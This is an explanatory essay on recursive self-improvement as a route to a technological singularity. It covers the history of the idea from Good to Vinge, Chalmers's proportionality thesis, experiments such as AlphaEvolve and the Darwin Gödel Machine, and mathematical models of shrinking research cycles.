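# Recursive self-improvement and the shortening of research cycles as the mechanism of a technological singularity

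## The argument and its terms

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. Most writers who expect one think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If machines become better than people at improving machines, and if each improved machine makes the next improvement come sooner, the time between advances shrinks, first in AI and later, in the strongest versions of the argument, across science. The idea dates from the 1960s and for decades concerned machines that nobody could build. That has begun to change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points to signs from the past year that AI systems speed up AI research.

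A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, by repeated calculation over data, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or a piece of code. Both use computing power, or "compute", which researchers count in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. Laboratories also use compute for experiments that test research ideas before a full training run. When an idea works, a smaller training run yields an equally capable model, so Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 (a language model OpenAI released in 2019), algorithmic progress raised that efficiency about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

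### From Good to Vinge

The term "singularity" predates the idea of recursive self-improvement. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, spoke of ever faster technical change approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993) cites the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and observes that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress by human inventors.

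The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

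Von Neumann had meanwhile reached a related but more cautious idea by considering automata that build other automata. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes a passage, published posthumously in 1966, in which he argues that this process degenerates below a critical level of complexity. Above that level, if the process is properly arranged, each automaton can produce others more complex than itself. Good's explosion follows from a definition, while von Neumann's depends on the process exceeding this threshold. Economists who model AI research in the 2020s have reached a position much closer to von Neumann's.

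Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the outcome the singularity in 1983 and popularised the term with his 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium. His argument centred on speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Vinge saw "no reason" why this progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. This was the original form of the shrinking gap, and he supported it with an analogy but no model. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

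Vinge also described one way the singularity might fail to happen. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than the computers of his day suggested, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work it required. The world would then have some very powerful computers, but no runaway improvement.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Cunningham and colleagues credit its popularity, and plausibly its origin, to works of 2001 and 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. He applied it to what he called seed AI, a system designed to understand and modify itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky turned Good's assertion into a question about growth rates: how much new cognitive ability results when a system uses the ability it already has to build better minds?

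### The premise that Good left out

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out what Good's inference assumes. He uses "AI" for machine intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for intelligence above that of the cleverest human, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Each includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

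Good's reasoning concerns the third premise, and Chalmers lays it out as a mathematical induction. Call the first system above human level AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the margin by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀. Suppose that every system in the series can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. Then AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and enough repetitions produce AI++. The induction is sound, so the conclusion depends on the supposition, which Chalmers derives from what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

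Good's passage does not establish this. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one that people could not have designed, but how much better that one will be remains open. If every generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the forty-ninth reaches more than a hundred times the starting level. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5, halving each time. Every machine in this series designs a better one, for ever, as Good said, but the series never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore right only if something rules out the second series, as the proportionality thesis does.

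Yampolskiy gives a more everyday example, in which a program that rewrites other programs to run faster is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The process stops despite feedback at every pass, because the rewritten program runs faster but applies the same rules as before, so it is no better at finding improvements.

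Chalmers knew that the proportionality thesis was the weak point of his argument. His article drew 26 replies, and in his answer to them he called the thesis the key issue and regretted that no commentator had concentrated on it. One of the commentators, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had objected that a series of ever smaller improvements converges to a limit. Chalmers replied that the fixed margin δ excludes such a series by definition, but he granted that a critic can reject the premise that introduces δ. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, and the obvious reason is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better need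 not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better.

Chalmers supported the thesis by arguing that small differences in ability produce large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, whose abilities led to the computer, while an average person's led to nothing comparable. This example gives the thesis only limited support, because it compares two people at one moment, with the same discoveries still to be made, whereas the thesis concerns a long line of designers, each of whom starts after its predecessors have made the easier discoveries. Chalmers also admitted that the thesis can be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another, such as a logarithmic one. This is a good reason to measure something more definite than intelligence, and most of the later economic models do, usually algorithmic efficiency.

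### Five steps

The proportionality thesis packs together claims that could fail separately, and it leaves out others that a singularity built on ever shorter research cycles would require. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. AI systems come to do AI research better than people do.
2. Better systems make further improvements faster, or make larger ones.
3. These gains exceed the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
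4. The cycle from one system to its successor can keep getting shorter.
5. The speed-up reaches science in general, and fields accelerate one another.

Good made the first step true by definition. In practice it happens gradually, and Chalmers noted that the recursion could in principle start below human level, with any system that can produce a significantly better one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that it actually does. They call research automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Laboratories might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption.

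The second step is easy to accept, since better tools usually help. If the proportionality thesis fails, it fails at the third step. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that it may not if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs into a bottleneck such as a shortage of compute or data.

Chalmers's conclusion does not include the fourth step. By "soon after" he means "within decades", and to conclude anything faster he adds the premise that machines above human level will run on hardware much faster than brains. He considers an explosion of speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had modelled in 1985, logically independent of an explosion of intelligence, because capability could climb without limit through cycles that all take the same time. The length of a cycle, from one system to the improved system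 that carries out the next cycle, is called the generation time. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity at a finite date, which he calls singular growth, only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, without ever becoming singular.

On the fifth step, Chalmers distinguishes a capacity that amplifies itself from the capacities people care about. Programming ability might amplify itself, since better programmers can write better programming systems. The ability to do science probably does not, and would explode only to the extent that it rises with a capacity that does. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point in economic terms by distinguishing narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI systems, from the broad ones that matter to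 the rest of the economy. A laboratory could in principle complete the first four steps with a machine that was good at little except AI research.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the uses of the word "singularity" into three schools. For the intelligence explosion school, which descends from Good, the singularity is the feedback process itself. For the event horizon school, which follows Vinge, it is the limit of prediction, where in Vinge's words "our models must be discarded". The accelerating change school, which Yudkowsky linked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change has always led to faster change, so that it is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster 500 years ago than 5,000 years ago.

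People often conflate accelerating change, Vinge's view of the singularity and the intelligence explosion, although the three ideas conflict. The strong form of the accelerating change view holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves that make the future fairly predictable, whereas Vinge holds that prediction breaks down. Steady exponential growth also doesn't require machines to do the designing. An intelligence explosion could be slow enough for people to follow, or could end at a modest ceiling that people had expected.

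In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad follows earlier work in taking any singularity hypothesis to name a quantity, claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. Each part needs its own evidence, so a chart of rapidly improving AI models may help show that a quantity is growing, but it doesn't show that the growth will cause a discontinuity.

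### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The newer term is even less clearly defined. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham are researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note published by METR, they wrote that everyone agrees the term refers to models' capabilities feeding back into the improvement of models, but people disagree about how much feedback is needed for the term to apply.

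Some writers apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any help AI gives in building later AI systems. The note puts the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk in this group. The programmer Simon Willison gives a typical definition, "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison 2026). Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they say that no such system exists yet. Clark has also used the term more broadly. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026), a collection of definitions since Good, quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which gains in the laboratories' productivity compound.

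A third group requires growth that is faster than exponential. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert sets out three conditions in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects: the loop must be closed, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the one before, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. He thinks that models will become central to AI development but that friction will undermine all three conditions, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Yampolskiy similarly defines a recursively self-improving system as one that "gets better at getting better" and in theory escapes diminishing returns, which makes the third step of the argument part of the definition.

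A company can say that recursive self-improvement has begun while its critics deny it, and both can be right because they use the term differently. Neither claim settles whether progress will accelerate. Academic labels are also inconsistent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" lump together fundamentally different ambitions. The least committal definition is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Its advantage is that it assumes nothing about speed.

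Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger claim that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Full automation of research does not guarantee this. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter definition than Chalmers's, which requires only a rapid rise to superintelligence. An economist who doubts an intelligence explosion could mean either.

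Writers also disagree about what the "self" is. Yampolskiy declined to count human scientists using better tools to write better AI software as self-improvement, because the scientists themselves remain unenhanced. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) draws the boundary around the whole research system, including people and laboratories, and asks whether a small gain in capability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. If it does, gains amplify from one development cycle to the next; otherwise they fade. In his basic model, extra staff or compute speeds up progress without changing whether gains amplify or fade, so rapid progress does not prove amplification. Amplification may also be too slow to notice at first. The number of people involved does not determine the outcome either. A laboratory with many researchers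 could pass on its AI systems' contributions efficiently, while a highly autonomous one could lose most of its gains because the work failed evaluation or never reached the next model.

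## How an AI system helps build its successor

Researchers at an AI laboratory improve its models by repeating a cycle: they choose an idea, write the code for it, test it in small experiments, put what works into a large training run, evaluate the resulting model and start using it. Until recently, people drove every step. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company now delegates a growing share of the steps to its own models. The process becomes recursive when a new model does part of the work in the next round. How much this helps depends on which steps the model has taken over and whether it is better at them than the previous model was.

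### One round of research

A round starts with a decision about what to try. In the system that *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes, engineers write a research plan that sets the data, the measure of success, the time budget and the number of experiments that may run at once. They can also list ideas to explore and changes to avoid. If they list no ideas, the agent (a language model that can run code and use tools) reads the existing code and the results of earlier experiments and picks its own directions. The agent produces a hypothesis specific enough to program, such as using a different optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts a model's numbers).

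Next the agent writes the code. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Some of that code tests the idea at hand, and some prepares data or builds tools that later experiments will reuse.

A small experiment can estimate the result of a full training run with far less compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AutoResearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, trains a model for about five minutes, measures its error on data held back from training, and keeps the edit only if the error fell. Agents can also test an idea without training a model. In *Prime Agent* (2026), models simulated a candidate optimiser on artificial data before trying it in a training run. The results guide the choice of the next idea, and the successful changes are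 used in the large run.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) used the keep-or-discard rule with one experiment at a time and found it convenient. But the rule makes the search greedy, because the agent can only build on the best result so far. The agent therefore discards an idea that makes results worse at first, even if it would lead to an improvement two changes later.

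An AI system can assemble the data for the large training run, watch for faults and restart failed jobs. But most of the run's time goes to computation, which a more capable system can shorten only by finding a more efficient training recipe beforehand. The run produces a new model, which is then evaluated.

Evaluation determines what counts as an improvement, so a bad test misdirects every later round. Software can mark mathematics and coding problems, and an AI system can write more tests or review the failures. Zhou and colleagues point out that in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, scores arrive late, are noisy and measure only part of the ability in question. For example, one common test of instruction-following checks only the instructions that a program can verify.

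The laboratory then uses the new model as a researcher, with copies of it proposing the ideas and writing the code for the next round. In Interconnects, Lambert doubts that this step adds as much as one might expect, because a model that has improved at some tasks is not necessarily better at designing experiments or building models.

### Fast loops and slow loops

Many rounds of self-improvement involve no large training run. A laboratory can set up a feedback loop to improve any part of an AI system that AI can help with, from the software built around a model to the factory that makes its chips. The cycle lengths below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

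| Loop | What changes | Typical cycle | What sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software around a model | Instructions, tools and working procedure | Hours to days | The ability of the unchanged model |
| Low-level code optimisation | Programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on chips | Days | The peak speed of the chip |
| Fine-tuning | The model's numbers, starting from an existing model | Hours to weeks | What the base model learned, and the quality of data and scoring |
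| Pretraining | Architecture, data and method of the main training run | Weeks to months | How far algorithmic efficiency can still rise, which nobody knows |
| Chip design | Circuits and their layout | A year or more | Physics, and what factories can make |
| Chip manufacture | Factories and the machines in them | Several years | Materials, energy and investment |

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, orders the loops in much the same way. It expects AI to automate software research first, where the main delay is training new models. Next comes chip technology, which it takes to include the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Chip production comes last because it requires building new factories. *Recursive self improvement is three different things*, a post on the forum LessWrong,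 adds that within software, improving the research process is slower and needs far more capital than improving the software around a model.

Revenue from AI can also drive the manufacturing loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does office work that might earn $20 or more an hour. The revenue buys more chips, which serve more users and train better models. According to the article, the evidence for this loop is stronger than the evidence for the algorithmic one.

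The fastest improvement loops tend to have the least room for improvement. Suppose a program uses 50 per cent of its chip's arithmetic capacity. No rewrite can push that past 100 per cent, so even the best programmer can at most double the program's speed. If each round removes half of the remaining waste, use of the chip rises from 50 per cent to 75, then 87.5, then 93.75. The successive speed-ups are 50 per cent, 17 per cent and 7 per cent, and after the third round a further speed-up of less than 7 per cent is possible. Running the rounds daily instead of monthly approaches the limit sooner but does not raise it. Yampolskiy's self-rewriting program stopped improving for the same reason.

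A stalled loop can start again if something outside it changes. A new chip creates new inefficiencies for code optimisation to remove, and a new base model makes further improvements to the software around it possible. Over several years, the fast loops can keep contributing, but only as often as the slower loops produce such changes.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve has helped train the models it runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced it as a coding agent that searches over computer programs. The user supplies a problem description and a starting program, usually a naive one. Two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth, propose changes to the code. An evaluator runs and scores each new program, a database stores the results, and the better programs go into the prompts for the next proposals. The user typically provides the evaluator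 too, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains.

Google applied several of the results to its own computing. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. A better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication made one kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) in Gemini 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, Google's AI chip. Kernel work that used to take experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in TPU design and reported that it had found better policies for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

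These savings are significant at Google's scale, but the kernel also shows how limited the gains from speeding up one component are. Code that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If that cut total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would save at most that 5 per cent.

Google DeepMind's account gives no evidence that the search improved AlphaEvolve's own ability to search. The Gemini models, the evolutionary procedure and the evaluator all stay fixed during a search. A faster kernel does the same multiplication in less time, so a Gemini model trained with it should take less compute to train but be no more inventive. The recovered compute can be used for more experiments, which is a weak feedback. People also decide what to ask for, and this can be most of the work. *Intentmaking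 and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more literal attempt at self-improvement is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its coding agent edits its own code, tries the new version on programming tasks and archives that version if it can still edit code.

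The first agent was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. Because the system keeps the whole archive, it can build on agents that a greedy search would discard. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

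After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from public Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. The gains carried over when Zhang and colleagues switched to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

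Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improved agent was also better at making the next improvement. They ran a control in which the original agent made all the modifications, so its descendants got better at the tests but never did the modifying. Progress in the control tapered off quickly, and the self-modifying version overtook it. This is direct evidence of feedback, which neither AlphaEvolve's savings nor a rising benchmark score alone could provide. The evidence covers a narrow range, however, because the language model and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed throughout. Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits what the system can achieve. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or one new agent every four hours on average.

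The design also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, but fixing a reported fault requires less judgement than deciding which feature an agent lacks. Later work has tried to loosen these restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the modification procedure itself editable.

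### Agents that train a model

Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because of its cost. In Athanor, a 2026 system from Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance and several universities, agents do this kind of training, but on a model other than their own. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, had to turn a small raw model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a capable general assistant. They chose the data, wrote the training programs, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. They received no research advice and could not use a stronger model as a teacher.

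In 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000, the agents raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3. The developer's own fine-tuned version scores 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, their version scored 48.2 and the developer's 47.9. These margins are too small to show that the agents did better than the developer, and under the scoring procedure used during the campaign their version scored slightly lower, at 66.1 against 66.4. The agents still matched the work of professionals in under five days, although stronger models had generated much of the public data they used for training.

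The record of 500 jobs shows that all four agents settled on the same collection of worked reasoning examples within the first hour. They then combined known methods, merged one another's models and tried few alternatives. They were good at noticing data in the wrong format or of the wrong difficulty, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) likewise found that its agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as structurally new as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

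In Athanor, the evaluator, the hidden tests and the research agents stayed fixed. The improved Qwen model did not conduct the next round, and with four billion parameters it would have been a much weaker researcher than Claude Opus 5.5. Zhou and colleagues therefore call their experiment a weaker form of recursive self-improvement. Between campaigns, people improved the agents' working environment by reading the records and fixing whatever had slowed the agents down. They also removed the requirements to fill in a form for every recipe and get approval for every experiment, which had held stronger agents back more than they helped.

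### One program or a whole laboratory

None of these systems looks much like the machine in Good's argument, which designs its successor by itself. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks this picture was always misleading. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he contrasts a single entity that modifies itself with today's AI research, which speeds up as many specialised tools take over routine tasks and people connect them into workflows. These tools are often AI systems that the same research then improves.

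Drexler's main example predates language models. For each new type of network, researchers once worked out by hand the formulas for adjusting its numbers during training. Software then automated this mathematics, so many people could do work that had required specialists. Drexler expects similar automation to remove one bottleneck after another in coding, data preparation and experiment tracking. He says that removing a single bottleneck brings only a modest gain, but removing all of them would amount to a revolution.

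Drexler's account describes AlphaEvolve's place at Google far better than the older picture does. Yampolskiy would call this indirect recursive improvement, as opposed to the direct kind, in which the system makes all the changes itself. If Drexler is right, anyone looking for the start of an intelligence explosion may have no particular machine to watch. His account is weaker evidence about speed. He says that recursive improvement is already happening and that only the timing of full automation remains open. His examples show tools making research easier, but they don't establish that each round of tool-building makes the next easier still.

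### A test for recursion

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, turns that missing comparison into a formal test. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, measures a system by the work it needs to reach a given result with a given amount of outside information. Producing a better system is one such result. Let *w*ₜ(*q*) be the least work with which system *t* can produce a successor that is better than itself by an amount *q*. A round shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

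- System *t* helped to produce system *t* + 1, so that changing some part of system *t* would have changed the outcome.
- The successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, so that *w*ₜ₊₁(*q*) < *w*ₜ(*q*), or can make a larger improvement with the same work and information.

Recursive self-improvement, in Sunehag's sense, requires such gains along a whole chain of systems, with the evaluator and the method of counting work unchanged.

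The comparison has to be relative to each system's own starting point, because an agent that scores 50 per cent will reach 60 per cent more easily than one that scores 20. A successor passes the test if the next improvement of comparable size takes fewer steps than the last one did. This is stricter than requiring a higher benchmark score, but it sets no minimum saving, so a successor that saved one step in a million would pass. The savings also can't continue for ever. If the first improvement took *w*₀ steps, the number of steps can fall at most *w*₀ − 1 times for improvements of the same size. A longer chain needs larger improvements or different amounts of outside information.

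By this standard, Athanor does not meet the second condition, because the small model it produced was never shown to be a better researcher than the agents that trained it. AlphaEvolve contributed to training later Gemini models, but Google DeepMind has not reported comparing how much work successive versions need to make a similar discovery. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to meeting the condition. Its control experiment indicates that the evolved agents were better at making modifications than the original agent, but the experiment compares whole runs, so it cannot confirm a gain at every generation.

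Sunehag also says that human and machine work should be counted separately, because one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a laboratory can supply 100 hours of researchers' time and 10,000 hours of chip time a day. An improvement that needs 3,000 researcher-hours and 100,000 chip-hours takes at least 30 days, because the researchers' time is the bottleneck. If agents then take over much of the work, the next comparable improvement might need 1,000 researcher-hours and 150,000 chip-hours. With people and chips working in parallel, it could be ready in 15 days, despite using 50% more computation. Chip time is now the bottleneck, so saving more of the researchers' time would not shorten the work further. A laboratory can thus get faster for a while even as each improvement needs more computation than the last.

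## How shorter research cycles compress the time between advances

A laboratory that needs 30 days for one improvement and 15 for the next has halved its research cycle. If the cycle kept halving, the third improvement would take 7.5 days, the fourth less than four, and infinitely many improvements would fit into 60 days. Arguments that machine-driven research could reach a singularity within a few years often rest on this kind of sum. Whether real research could follow such a series depends mainly on how far the cycle can shrink.

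### The four-year series

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the price of computing, which at the time halved about every four years. He assumed that the price falls at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists at work. Once a machine can do a computer scientist's job, buying more machines increases that number. When there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the price halves every two years instead of four. The same money then buys more artificial scientists, who bring the price down even faster.

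Let *c* be the size of the community and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, both equal to 1 at the start. Let *R* be annual spending, measured so that at *R* = 1 a year's money would buy a second community at the starting price. Solomonoff's model is then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173*c*,

where 0.173 is the value that makes the price halve every four years if *c* stays at 1. For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff put that date at 4.6 years for *R* = 1, 11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.5 years for *R* = 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in spending delays it less than fivefold. He did not believe in the infinity itself. Infinities in science, he wrote, usually show that the equations stop being valid as they approach that point. In the 11-year case he expected growth of at least a factor of 100.

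Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in a mailing-list post in November 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are machines running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one calendar year, and the two years' work after that in six months:

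2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Each doubling takes half the time left before the end of year 4. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast, and about a day and a half remains. Ord credits this series to Solomonoff, whose paper describes the same kind of feedback but doesn't use these numbers. Chalmers points out that such a speed explosion could raise intelligence too. If each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would exceed every finite level within the four years.

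The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work and that all of this work speeds up as the machines do. Yudkowsky was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that smarter beings would take longer to make it. Hanson (1996) answered that computer power is not the same as intelligence and that the doubling claim needed a more detailed argument. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends in his later work.

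The intervals between doublings can still add up to a finite time even if each doubling is harder than the last. If each doubling requires 50 per cent more work than the one before, but the machines doing it are twice as fast, it takes three-quarters as long. The intervals 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … then add up to eight years. If the work doubles each time, the two effects cancel and a doubling comes every two years indefinitely. If the work more than doubles, the intervals get longer.

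### How weak the feedback can be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. At first he assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies computing speed, *V*, so that *V* = *e*ᵂ. Speed then grows exponentially while people add to knowledge at a steady rate. If computers take over and add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

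Moravec considered *V* = *e*ᵂ "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge makes some old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock takes more computation to search. He tried weaker relations between knowledge and computing power, and was surprised to find that a singularity still occurred with *V* = *W*², a relation that would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. Growth slowed to an exponential only when he reduced the relation to *V* = *W*.

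The programmer Hal Finney, whom Hanson (1999) quotes, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would cause friction. Moravec had weakened the assumed effect of knowledge on computing speed, but not the effect of speed on new knowledge. Weakening both can remove the singularity. If *V* = *W*² but knowledge grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of computing power, that rate is proportional to *W*, and growth is exponential again.

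A single equation, which recent economic models of AI research also use, covers all these cases:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ.

*A* is the capability of AI systems, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it improves, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* measures the strength of the feedback, since doubling *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2ᵖ. Its value depends on how the gains from better researchers compare with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The percentage growth rate is *kA*ᵖ⁻¹. As *A* rises, this rate falls if *p* is below 1, stays constant if *p* equals 1 and rises if *p* is above 1. Every case in the table starts at *A* = 1 with *k* = 0.25 a year.

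| *p* | Type of growth | *A* after 20 years | *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 6 | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 12 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 148 | Never |
| 1.1 | Singular | 1,024 | Year 40 |
| 1.5 | Singular | No finite value | Year 8 |
| 2 | Singular | No finite value | Year 4 |

The row for *p* = 2 is Yudkowsky's series in continuous form, in which the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. The singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1, and at exactly 1 there is none.

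In this equation, all growth faster than exponential is singular because the feedback is a power of *A*. Other forms of feedback can behave differently. If capability improves at a rate *f*(*A*), gaining one small unit takes a time proportional to 1/*f*(*A*), so the time to infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting level upwards. Growth is singular only if that integral is finite. Moravec found that the integral is infinite for *f*(*A*) = *A*(1 + log *A*). The logarithm of *A* then grows exponentially, much as if the number of digits in *A* doubled every year. Capability would go from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after ten years it would have over a thousand digits, but it would never become infinite.

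Ord notes that Kurzweil thought this kind of growth more plausible than a true singularity, because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* describes growth rates that would look vertical to people but remain finite. In the continuous model, growth can be super-exponential without ever becoming singular only if the feedback falls within a very narrow range, but this range is much wider when research comes in steps.

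### Why the length of a step matters

The continuous equation assumes that every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to finish a better system before that system can do any research. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel that distance, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a continuous model works well enough, but a step in AI research can take months or years.

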